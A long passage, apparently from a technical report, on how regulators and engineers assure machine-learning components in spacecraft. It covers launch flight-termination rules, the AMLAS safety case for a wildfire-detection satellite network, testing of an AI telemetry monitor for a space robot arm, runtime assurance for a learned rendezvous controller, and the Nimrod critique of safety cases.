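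The FAA's licensing rules, Part 450, as adopted in 2020, limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch. The strictest requirements for a flight safety system apply when a foreseeable failure, if it happened, would be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties. The system must then have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so the rules allow engineers to combine design, analysis and testing.

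US launch ranges add detailed engineering requirements through RCC 319, a standard from the Range Commanders Council, which represents the government's test ranges. The standard requires the system to have duplicate equipment, so that no single fault disables it, and to be separate from the rocket's other systems. The hardware must also be tested in conditions harsher than those expected in flight.

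A system that can blow up a rocket was a good candidate for early approval because its task is unusually easy to check. It makes one decision from a few measurements, so reviewers can read every rule and run the software against thousands of simulated flights, including ones that barely cross a limit. NASA also flew early versions on a sounding rocket in 2006 and a Falcon 1 in 2007, before such systems had authority over a launch. Ending a flight is also usually safe, because doing so inside the limits keeps debris away from people. A false alarm on an uncrewed rocket destroys the vehicle and its payload but should not hurt anyone.

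Even so, correct software is not enough. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the decision to destroy the rocket was sound, but the explosive charges were too weak for its structure. SpaceX reported that the system ordered destruction and the charges fired, but that the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay, which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put at about 40 seconds.

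Flight termination shows that a regulator will allow a computer to take an irreversible action alone when people can examine its rules in advance. It is therefore a strong precedent for autonomy but a very weak one for machine learning, because a network that judged from camera images whether a docking was going wrong would have no such rules to examine.

### Requirements that carry over

*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) covers spacecraft alongside advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis and drones. Treating the two fields together makes sense for much of the development work, because a stated operational domain, controlled data, an independent test set and a model that stays fixed in service are as useful in orbit as in the air. The European space handbook already recommends most of these practices.

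The machine learning constituent would be a useful addition. A docking camera's software might crop and brighten each image before the network sees it, and a fault in that step could be as dangerous as a bad weight in the network. Treating the image processing and the network as one unit makes it less likely that no team checks for such a fault. The FAA's six characteristics also need little change for use in spacecraft, although gathering the evidence for them would be harder.

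Spacecraft designers could adopt two requirements from the launch rules, the separation of the safeguard from the system it guards and the time limit on acting without valid data. Neither requirement depends on whether the main system is a neural network.

### Requirements that need changing

Aircraft makers spread the cost of approval over many copies of a design. A regulator approves an aircraft type, and each aircraft then has to match the approved design. A team building a single planetary probe would pay for the whole process for one spacecraft. Large satellite constellations are more like aircraft types, though operators often change the design between batches.

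Approving individual components would suit one-off missions better. A supplier could assemble evidence for a navigation camera and its neural network, and each mission would then have to show that its conditions fall within the range tested. Aviation already approves some equipment separately from the aircraft that carries it. But EASA's guidance requires a new analysis whenever the computer running the model changes, and earlier approval does not automatically remain valid. Spacecraft differ so much in their computers, lighting and targets that missions might have to repeat much of the work.

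Fleet size also affects what regulators can learn after approval. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so rare faults have many chances to appear, and investigators can often recover recorders from a wreck. One satellite working for ten years accumulates fewer than 90,000 hours. A constellation of 5,000 satellites accumulates about 44 million hours in a year, a total comparable to aviation's, but most of those hours are uneventful and provide little evidence of how the software handles a close approach. Aviation's requirement to record data in service is still worth keeping, but spacecraft would have to transmit the important records to Earth early because nobody can retrieve them after contact is lost.

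The scale of harm needs the most work. Aviation's safety levels depend largely on injuries to people on board and on the crew's ability to cope, and the launch rules count expected casualties among the public. By either measure, a collision between two uncrewed satellites could rate as almost harmless, even though it might leave debris in a busy orbit for decades or cut off a service that people rely on. European space standards can rate such a collision as catastrophic, but that rating does not establish how much debris, or how long an outage, should count as equivalent to a casualty. The launch measure works for re-entry, when falling wreckage can hit people.

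### Requirements with no counterpart

Many of aviation's early approvals of AI rely on a pilot who can reject its advice. A distant spacecraft has nobody who can do that in time. Engineers therefore have to replace the requirement for immediate human override with onboard protection, because a better display or more training cannot satisfy that requirement.

Flight termination provides that protection for a rocket, but destroying a satellite in orbit to prevent a collision would create the debris that the operator was trying to avoid. Switching off the satellite's engines would not stop it, because it would keep moving along its orbit. For each stage of a mission, designers have to find a state that the spacecraft can safely enter when its software fails. During an approach to another satellite, that may mean choosing a path that would carry the spacecraft past its target if its engines stopped.

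## How is a safety case built for a machine-learning component on a satellite?

The European machine learning handbook sets no threshold for accepting a learned component, so each project has to argue that its own component is safe enough, usually in a safety case. An early example is *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023), by a team from the University of York and Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. The team describes its work as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component.

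The component is a neural network that detects wildfires in satellite images. It does not control the satellite, so its mistakes cannot cause a collision. This makes its safety case easier to build than one for a docking network, although a missed fire can still kill people on the ground.

### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram that shows which evidence supports which claim. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, now publishes its rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The standard defines six main elements, shown here with examples from the wildfire case.

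| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The fire detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | Argue separately about the detector's development and its deployment |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The results of the independent tests |
| Context | Information that readers need to interpret a claim | A description of the satellites and of Oregon, the area they watch |
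| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The safety requirements for the whole alert system are correct |
| Justification | A reason for accepting a claim or strategy | An explanation of why the developers' test results satisfy the requirements |

A reader starts with the main goal at the top and follows the arrows down to the evidence. If a goal is supported by two smaller goals, the author is claiming that together they are enough to establish it. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. The 2021 version added ways to record defeaters, the safety engineers' term for objections to a claim.

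SCSC stresses that using GSN does not make the argument true, and recommends that authors and reviewers look for weaknesses in it. For example, the wildfire detector could satisfy every requirement in the GSN diagram and still be dangerous if the assumption about those requirements were wrong.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The wildfire team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that York researchers developed for building this kind of argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe six stages:

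1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the component, the system around it and the environment. They then decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to satisfy.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for a model. Some concern its performance and others its robustness, meaning how well it copes when conditions vary.
3. **Data.** They specify what data the model needs and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
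4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one using the internal test data and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not used. It can add mathematical proofs where the model is small enough.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on its intended hardware, test it again and plan how to monitor it in use.

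Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, which is a diagram of an argument with blanks for the project's details. Patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The stages run alongside development, and the team may have to go back and change the requirements or collect more data after a failure late in the process.

Much of AMLAS resembles the European handbook, but AMLAS also requires an argument that the result of each stage is good enough for the next. For instance, the data requirements must be shown to be strict enough to produce a model that meets the safety requirements. In the wildfire case, these arguments are often weaker than the test results.

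### From two hazards to measurable requirements

The planned system has eight small satellites orbiting at 450 kilometres. Each carries a camera that records visible and infrared light, and a neural network that marks the pixels showing fire. A full image is 20.4 megabytes, so a satellite can send only about 30 during an eight-minute pass over the ground station. A text alert giving the fire's position is 5 kilobytes, and sending 30 alerts would take 0.12 seconds. Hawkins and colleagues compare the system with FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-reporting service, which in the worst case might report a fire about 51 hours after it became visible.

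The team identified two hazards. The emergency services could miss a fire, or they could respond to a false alarm and be unavailable for a real fire. Four requirements for the whole system follow from these hazards, and meeting three of them depends partly on the network.

| Hazard | Requirement for the alert system | Requirement for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Place a fire within 200 metres of its true location | Mark only points less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
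| Missed fire | Inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite photographs in the area | Detect 95% of real fires that exceed an accepted intensity threshold |
| False emergency | Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month | Report a fire where there is none no more than 52 times a month |

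To meet its robustness requirement, the network must also perform this well on five types of land, including urban land, and across a range of fire sizes, cloud cover, seasons and times of day. Its operational domain excludes deserts, the sea, night, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

The figures of 95% and 52 both come from FIRMS, which misses about 5% of fires and raises about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, among roughly 5,000 detections. Matching a service that people already rely on is a reasonable starting point, but the wildfire team made a mistake by allowing its system the same number of false alerts in Oregon alone.

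A monthly limit is also hard to test, because a test set is a collection of images that doesn't correspond to any period of time. Paterson and colleagues address this problem with the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. They start from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs the car would pass and how many video frames would show each one. From this they derive a requirement that engineers can test, which is that the network must detect the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. The wildfire team could similarly have divided its monthly limit by the number of images the satellites would take of Oregon in a month. Instead, it left the limit as a monthly count, which caused problems when the results came in.

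### Data and training

The team wrote ten data requirements under four headings. The data had to be relevant to the satellite's camera and surroundings, complete enough to cover combinations of land, cloud and fire size, accurately labelled, and balanced between common and rare cases. Most of the data came from images of South America taken in 2018 by Landsat-8, an American Earth-observation satellite. The team chose areas with temperate rainforest, such as parts of Chile and Argentina, because they resemble Oregon.

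The fire labels came from a set of formulas applied to seven of the bands of light that Landsat-8 records, and the team checked a sample by eye. The network then learned to reproduce those labels from only three bands. A high test score therefore means that the network's output matches that of the formulas, which can misclassify intense heat in a city as a fire. Hawkins and colleagues do not compare the network with the obvious alternative of running the formulas on the satellite.

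The accuracy requirement for the labels was also too loose to guarantee the safety requirement, which is that the system must place fires within 200 metres. It allowed a label to extend up to 6 pixels beyond the real fire. The team reported that the network's output was always within 6 pixels of the label, so the total error could approach 12 pixels, or 360 metres. The labels may well have been more accurate than required.

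The Landsat-8 training images may also not be relevant enough to the planned camera. Each Landsat-8 pixel is 30 metres across on the ground, while the camera's best resolution is 10 metres. At that resolution, a fire would cover nine times as many pixels as it did in training, unless the software shrank the images first.

The developers chose U-Net, a common neural network design for classifying each pixel in an image. Their first version worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed significant areas of fire. They switched to tiles of 48 by 48 pixels, which gave the network more examples of fires cut off by the edge of a tile, and adapted the design to match.

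They scored the result by overlap, dividing the area that both the network and the label marked as fire by the area that either marked as fire. They did the same for the area without fire and averaged the two scores. A perfect match scores 1, and the network averaged 0.93 on 1,000 test tiles.

The developers counted a missed fire when the overlap for fire was below 0.3, and a false alarm when the overlap for the fire-free area was below 0.99. They chose both thresholds after looking at the scores. By these rules, the network had 8 missed fires and no false alarms in the 1,000 tiles.

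Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The network could mark 23 of the 2,304 pixels in a tile with no fire as burning, an area of about two hectares, without breaking the false-alarm rule. Taken literally, the rule for missed fires would count such a tile as a miss, so some of the eight recorded misses may be false alarms. The developers also concluded that the network had found 99.2% of fires, but they had divided by the number of tiles instead of the number of fires. If fewer than 160 tiles contained a fire, eight misses would exceed the 5% allowed. The number was probably higher, because the team deliberately included many images with fire.

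The test was also small compared with the satellite's workload. The 1,000 tiles together contain about 70% as many pixels as a single frame from the planned camera, and the network has to process a frame every five seconds. Finding no false alarms in less than one frame's worth of pixels is very weak evidence about a month of operation. The developers ran a second test on 1,428 unlabeled tiles from Oregon and saw no missed fires when they compared the images with the network's output.

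### Independent verification

People from another organisation then collected new Landsat-8 images to look for realistic ways the network might fail. They used a different region for each type of land: New Zealand for rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairies for grassland. Within each region they varied the size of the fire and the amount of cloud, and included images without fire. The developers did not know which images contained fires.

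The network failed on every urban image, each time with many false detections. The labels may be part of the reason, since a network trained on hot city surfaces marked as fire would probably repeat the mistake. The network failed on one other image because the area it marked did not line up with the fire. The team had not found the cause of this misalignment when it published.

After the network failed in urban areas, Hawkins and colleagues stated in the safety case that it is unsuitable for cities. This is the clearest success of the exercise, because independent testers found a serious weakness before anyone depended on the system, even though the developers' own tests had shown no false alarms.

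However, writing down a limit doesn't remove the weakness. The robustness requirement included urban land, so the original claim was false and the team had to replace it with a narrower one. Someone also has to enforce the new limit. Software could discard every alert from a built-up area, but it might discard alerts about real fires at the edge of a town, where they threaten the most people.

The independent tests also had gaps. The testers found fires by looking them up in FIRMS, so their images mostly showed fires that the existing service had already detected. They included no fires between 30 and 100 metres long. They did include fires shorter than 30 metres, which should not have counted because they were outside the operational domain. The network was supposed to work in every season and at several times of day, but the testers selected images only by land, fire size and cloud.

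### A simulated pass over Oregon

The satellites had not flown, so the team used what it calls a hardware-in-the-loop simulation for the sixth stage. Such tests normally connect real flight hardware to a simulated spacecraft whose situation changes as the hardware responds. Here, the simulator supplied recorded Landsat-8 images of Oregon, and the network's answers could not affect the next image, which is acceptable when testing a detector but not a controller.

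The team checked the network's detections by eye. It had planned to compare them with FIRMS, but the two datasets came from satellites that passed over at different times, and fires change quickly. As displayed, burning pixels appear bright blue, but darker or duller blue is ambiguous, so the team counted the errors three times, with stricter rules for the ambiguous patches each time.

| How strictly the team judged | Missed fires | False alerts |
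|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections. The raw counts are safer to use than the published percentages, because the false-alert percentages do not match the stated method. By that method, 96 false alerts would be 10.4% of 921, but the published figure is 9.44%.

The result for missed fires is fairly strong. Even by the strictest rules, the network missed only 7, far below the 5% allowed. But this count depends on people who looked at the same images as the network, so both could miss a fire that the camera did not capture clearly. The independent tests are a useful supplement because people knew from another source where to find fires.

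The false alerts are a much bigger problem. Hawkins and colleagues write that the network "marginally missed" the monthly limit of 52 under the strictest rules, but it produced 96, almost twice the limit. They also count the moderate result of 27 as a success, yet they describe the 921 detections as coming from "the pass". If the 27 false alerts came from a single pass, a second similar pass in the same month would break the limit.

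Comparing the share of detections that are false avoids confusing per-pass counts with per-month counts. About 1% of FIRMS's detections are false, which would mean roughly 10 false alerts among 921 detections. The moderate count is nearly three times that, and the strict count almost ten times. The comparison is rough because one large fire can appear as several patches, each of which may count as a detection. But it agrees with the monthly figures, and only the generous count supports the claim that the network raises no more false alerts than the existing service.

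The consequences depend on what the emergency services do with an alert. Firefighters could check it against other sources, such as reports from people on the ground, before sending a crew. Frequent false alerts could still lead operators to ignore the system, a danger the team mentions.

### What AMLAS leaves to the rest of the safety case

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Someone else has to identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and show that the satellites, radio links, ground station and emergency services work together. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), for building a safety case for a complete autonomous system. Hawkins and colleagues left the safety case for the whole wildfire system out of their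 paper.

According to the published figures, the system must place a fire within 200 metres, and the network's error may take up 180 of them. In the worst case, this leaves 20 metres for all other errors combined, including uncertainty about where the camera was pointing, and the wider safety case would have to account for these. From 450 kilometres up, 20 metres on the ground corresponds to an angle of about 0.0025 degrees, which is a very demanding target for a small satellite. Matching the images to a map could help, but the wider safety case would have to show that it works.

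The three-hour deadline is another example. The team did not make the network responsible for meeting it, reasoning that this depends on how often satellites pass and how quickly they communicate. But the network's operational domain excludes night, so a fire that starts soon after dark could burn for many hours before the network is meant to detect it, however many satellites pass overhead.

The satellite might never photograph some fires. It moves about 35.7 kilometres over the ground in five seconds, but the longer side of a frame covers only 32.5 kilometres, so taking one frame every five seconds would leave gaps of at least 3 kilometres. The 95% requirement counts only fires that the satellite photographs, so a fire in a gap would not count as missed, and a safety case for the network alone gives nobody a reason to notice the problem. The figures may be rounded, and engineers could easily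 close the gaps by taking frames more often, although the network would then have less time for each one.

The safety case also has to remain valid after launch. Paterson and colleagues call for two kinds of monitoring. One checks whether the component still meets its requirements, so that the system can switch to a backup if not. The other checks whether the requirements are still right. They give the example of an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in hospitals revealed that it could correctly find cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not foreseen. For the wildfire satellites, operators could compare alerts with other fire records and send corrected software to orbit. Every correction would change the component, and the team left the effect of such updates on the safety case for future work.

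York's researchers acknowledge that some basic questions remain open, including how to choose precise measures of safety for a model and how to justify the data requirements. Both questions arose in the wildfire study. Paterson and colleagues also consider independent trials of AMLAS important, because York researchers both developed the method and led that study. They cite one such trial, on a system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians.

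### Later work in space

Murray Ireland, an engineer at Craft Prospect and co-author of the wildfire paper, says on the University of York's website that the company applied AMLAS first to the simulated wildfire mission and then to other autonomous space technologies. *The Astral Intelligence Toolbox* (Ireland, 2022) presents wildfire alerts as a sample application in a set of onboard software that the company planned to demonstrate in orbit. The presentation covers testing and assurance documents but has no AMLAS safety case. No published AMLAS case for a component working in orbit appears to have followed.

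European space projects would also have to fit AMLAS into their existing reviews. *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain* (Petrucci, 2025) notes that AMLAS does not fully match the verification and review process in ECSS standards, and proposes an extension called Aerosafe to close the gap.

In 2025, Craft Prospect won an ESA contract to develop machine learning that plans a spacecraft's movements for jobs such as removing debris and servicing satellites. University of Glasgow's *UofG engineers lend support to new ESA-funded project* (2025) describes plans for a hardware-in-the-loop simulator and a test campaign in 2026, but does not mention AMLAS. The project concentrates on reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying examples of good behaviour, but AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and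 stay fixed in use. York's researchers report that a medical team has applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, but still list reinforcement learning as an area where the method needs more work.

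## How does the argument change when AI advises operators or commands a spacecraft?

York's wildfire network only sends alerts, and its published safety case doesn't cover how people respond to them. An AI that monitors a spacecraft's telemetry needs a safety case that includes the controllers, because whether it helps depends on how they react. An AI that fires the thrusters may act before anyone can react, so its safety case depends far more on limits built into the spacecraft.

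MDA Space, a Canadian maker of space robots, and Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, have begun a safety case for an AI that advises operators. The AI runs on the ground and checks telemetry for signs that a robot is failing. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025), presented at an ESA conference in September 2025, reports early results. A follow-up paper, *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025), identifies the robot as an arm used in human spaceflight.

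Controllers already read the telemetry themselves and have if-then rules that flag simple faults. But engineers struggle to write rules for complex anomalies, and busy people miss subtle ones. The AI works alongside the rules and the controllers. A display combines all the results, and people still decide whether the arm moves.

### What the adviser has to achieve

The argument has two branches. The first is that the AI's actions are bounded, because it adds to what controllers see and cannot move the arm. The second is that the system's safety risk is lower with the AI than without it.

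The comparative claim is easier to meet than a claim that the AI is reliable, because an AI that misses a third of all anomalies could still catch some that people would have overlooked. But the comparison needs a baseline, and the presentation gives no figure for how many anomalies controllers and rules catch today.

Gasperski and colleagues divide the argument first by whether an anomaly is present, and then by whether the AI detects or misses it. Applying the same division to normal telemetry gives four outcomes in total.

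| | The AI raises an alarm | The AI raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly present | Controllers can act sooner, if they believe the alarm | Controllers and rules have to find the anomaly without help |
| No anomaly | Controllers lose time and may stop the arm needlessly | Work continues as before |

A miss does no added harm in this scheme if controllers still watch the telemetry as carefully as they did before, because without the AI there would have been no alarm either.

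### How controllers can undo the benefit

Suppose controllers working alone miss 10% of anomalies and the AI misses 20%. If their misses are independent and the controllers stay alert, only 2% of anomalies go undetected. If the controllers stop looking and wait for alarms, 20% go undetected, twice as many as without the AI. The AI does net harm if controllers miss more than half of the anomalies it misses, and testing the AI alone cannot show whether they do.

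A simulator trial could test this by having some controllers work with the AI and others without it. It would have to include long quiet periods, because a one-hour session with several planted faults would keep everyone alert.

The opposite danger is that frequent false alarms desensitise controllers. Casey and colleagues record this as a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim. They use eliminative argumentation, a variant of Goal Structuring Notation in which analysts build confidence in a claim by looking for defeaters and trying to remove them.

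There are two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support it. For example, a trial in which controllers stopped checking the telemetry themselves would rebut the claim that they will keep doing so. The human-factors part of the MDA Space argument uses a training manual as evidence, and an obvious undercutting defeater is that a manual shows what controllers were taught, which may differ from what they do late in a quiet shift. In September 2025 the team was still working on answers to some of the human-factors defeaters.

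### Tests that change the input

Metamorphic testing helps when engineers have few labelled anomalies. They change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The expected link between the input change and the output is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) applies the method to drones.

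The MDA Space study has 15 relations, including these:

- If the model correctly recognises an event as normal, it should still do so when engineers shift the timing by one second in either direction.
- If the model finds no anomaly in data with fewer than 2.5% outliers, it should report one after engineers add 5% random outliers to two of the inputs.

The highest-quality models failed 30 of 150 tests on each of these relations and on each of three others. The five identical counts suggest a common cause, such as one model that failed every time, but the presentation does not break the failures down.

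A one-in-five failure rate for a one-second shift would be worrying in service, because an arm that started moving slightly late might set off an alarm. But the engineers' expectation can also be wrong, since 5% outliers may only mean a noisy sensor. Gasperski and colleagues therefore treat the failures as mismatches between what engineers expect and what the model does.

Passing can also be misleading, because four of the five reported relations require the answer to stay "normal", and a model that never raised an alarm would pass all of those tests. The team is still investigating whether its relations can distinguish good models from bad ones.

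### How 96.6% and 50% can both be true

A model may handle each input value correctly on its own but fail on a particular combination. Combinatorial testing looks for such failures without trying every combination. Three on-off switches have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests include every pair of settings. Covering all pairs is called strength two, all triples strength three, and so on. In conventional software, tests up to strength six find about 99% of defects, according to research from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the team cites. Nobody has established a similar figure for learned models.

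The team averaged its results over several high-quality models and tested only part of the operational domain. Sensitivity is the share of anomalies the models detected, and specificity is the share of normal cases they classified as normal.

| Strength | Test cases | Passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50% |
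| 4 | 3,970 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 50% |

At strength four, the models passed 96.6% of the cases but got half of the normal ones wrong, which is possible only if almost every case contained an anomaly. The published figures imply about ten normal cases among the 3,970. To reach the reported total, the models would have detected roughly 3,829 of 3,960 anomalies and recognised five of the ten normal cases. At strength one there can have been no normal cases, since a single wrong answer would have brought the pass rate below 100%. The 0% in that row therefore does not measure how the models perform on normal cases.

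A detector that raised an alarm every time would have passed about 99.7% of the strength-four cases, more than the real models did, because nearly all of those cases contain anomalies. In service, nearly all telemetry is normal. If controllers received 10,000 recordings, ten of them with anomalies, a detector with these scores would find nine or ten of the anomalies and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

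Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true specificity anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The study gives a reasonable first estimate of how often the models miss the anomalies in its tests, but almost no information about false alarms. Estimating the false-alarm rate well would take thousands of normal recordings, which an operator with decades of telemetry should be able to supply.

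### A sketch for AI that commands a rendezvous

Once an AI controls the thrusters, comparing the system with the same system without AI is less useful, because the mission may be impossible to fly without it. The argument then has to rest mostly on the limits on the AI's actions. The following sketch uses invented numbers and does not describe a real mission.

Its main claim is that the spacecraft will not collide with its target while a learned controller steers the approach within a stated operational domain. Four smaller claims support it.

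The controller may only request small thruster firings that keep the spacecraft inside an approach corridor and below a speed limit that falls as it nears the target. Separate conventional software checks each request, which is called runtime assurance. The controller cannot change the limits or switch off the checks. Engineers then have to show that a wrong command cannot cause a collision, which is much easier than showing that a neural network never issues a wrong command. Hobbs and colleagues consider many valuable autonomous missions too risky to fly without mature runtime assurance.

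*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in understanding the surroundings from errors in deciding what to do. A controller may estimate the distance wrongly, or it may estimate it correctly and still plan a path through the target's solar panel. The limits have to catch both kinds of error. A safety-case template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) includes separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, which suggests that checking commands is not enough. A check on speed and position alone might not detect a jammed thruster until it is too late.

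The spacecraft can always retreat if it has enough fuel, a clear path and enough distance to stop before it reaches the target. Suppose it is closing at 0.2 metres per second, takes 10 seconds to detect a fault and can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. It travels 2 metres before braking and another 2 metres while braking, so it has to begin the retreat more than 4 metres from the target. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed at which DART hit MUBLCOM, the same spacecraft would need about 128 metres.

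Backing away may not always be right. The B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) warns that an autonomous system may have no single safe state. For example, firing the thrusters after a robotic arm has gripped the target could damage both spacecraft.

The argument must show that the sensing is valid, or that the spacecraft detects when it is not. The checking software needs its own distance measurements and a limit on how long it can act without valid data, as a flight termination system has. AIKO, a company that develops AI for spacecraft, describes a demonstration in a project called SAFEXPLAIN. The team simulated an approach to a satellite, then added sensor noise, delayed some camera frames and disturbed the model. The diagnostics detected every fault, while a separate safety module kept assessing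 whether docking was still feasible. This is useful evidence about the injected faults, but weak evidence about faults the team did not think of.

When AI commands a spacecraft, the argument must show that people can take over safely. If controllers need five minutes to understand the situation, a spacecraft closing on its target at 0.2 metres per second will travel 60 metres before they can act. Before handing over, it should move to a path that stays clear of the target with nobody steering. McDermid and colleagues suggest that sharing control between people and machines may be riskier than fuller autonomy, because supervision and handover are difficult. They also expect autonomous systems to leave their operational domains sometimes, and want them to remain safe where handing over to a person isn't feasible.

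| Claim | Evidence that engineers can produce now | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Limited authority | Analysis and tests of the conventional checking software | Experience in orbit with a learned controller pushing against the limits |
| Guaranteed retreat | Calculations for a steady target of known shape | Reliable predictions for a tumbling or damaged target |
| Valid sensing | Simulations with injected faults | Enough real images, and a measured rate at which the sensors fail together |
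| Safe handover | Procedures and simulator training | Measurements of how quickly and how well controllers take over |

The claims about sensing and handover have the weakest support. The retreat depends on sensing, because a spacecraft will not back away unless it detects that it is too close. Handover matters less if the retreat works without people, which is a good reason to design the mission that way.

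### The danger of arguing for safety

Critics object that an author who sets out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Their main example is RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. A recent safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the aircraft's safety case had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. No one who operated the aircraft or maintained it at its base had helped write the safety case. He concluded that military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. He also warned that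 Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that large diagrams offer "false comfort in complexity".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a similar criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises the problems she identified as confirmation bias, assurance that begins only after the design is finished, and paperwork for its own sake. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, reject the idea that people write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

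The MDA Space results show how easily this could happen. An author could enter "combinatorial testing: 96.6% passed" as evidence for the AI, and a reviewer who saw only the diagram would have little reason to object. Someone looking for a defeater would ask how many of the test cases were normal.

Hawkins proposes making that search routine. After adding each level of the argument, its writers look for reasons it might be wrong and deal with them before continuing. A project can go further and develop a counter-case, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as an argument meant to refute the claim. For the rendezvous, a second team could try to construct the most plausible sequence of permitted commands that ends in a collision. If the team succeeded, the designers would have to change the limits.

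Defeaters alone do not remove the bias, because the same authors can choose easy objections and accept weak answers to them. Independent review helps, but the Nimrod inquiry held the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, partly responsible for the failure, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Reviewers probably help more by collecting new evidence, as the independent testers of the wildfire network did, than by rereading the authors' evidence.

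Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", and to give front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing them. For an AI that monitors telemetry, this would mean involving the controllers in writing the case, since they are well placed to know when they stop checking the readings themselves.

Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, puts more weight on a regulator that challenges each safety case rigorously. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because he finds no source for it and considers it inconsistent with North Sea data. But he agrees with her that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and researchers cannot easily separate the effect of a safety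 case from that of other changes made at the same time. The best evidence he cites is a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that British safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards.

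## What can staged tests and onboard safeguards show?

The rendezvous safety case depends on evidence from realistic tests before flight and independent checks during it, both of which engineers can already do. Hobbs and colleagues combine the two in their 2026 paper as a way to close the trust gap. A learned controller goes through six increasingly realistic stages of testing, and onboard software continues to monitor it after launch.

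### Six stages of testing

Every stage is a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it observes next.

| Stage | What engineers add | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Basic mistakes, and rare conditions in which the controller fails |
| Detailed simulation | Models checked against data from real spacecraft | Unexpected interactions between subsystems, and motors reaching their limits |
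| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Late commands and faulty exchanges of data |
| Hardware in the loop | Real control electronics, sensors or motors | Differences between real components and their models |
| Physical emulation | Moving bodies in a laboratory | Problems with cameras, noise and physical contact |
| Orbit | The complete spacecraft in space | Combinations of conditions that no laboratory reproduces |

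Simple simulations are fast enough for engineers to run thousands of them to search for failures. But the simulated satellite may turn more easily than a real one could. Most satellites turn by changing the speed of their reaction wheels, and a detailed simulation limits how fast those wheels can spin and how quickly they can change speed.

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on the flight computer while a simulator on another machine supplies the readings. This shows whether a short delay in the computer makes the satellite overshoot. Hardware-in-the-loop tests then connect the controller to real components, which may respond in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

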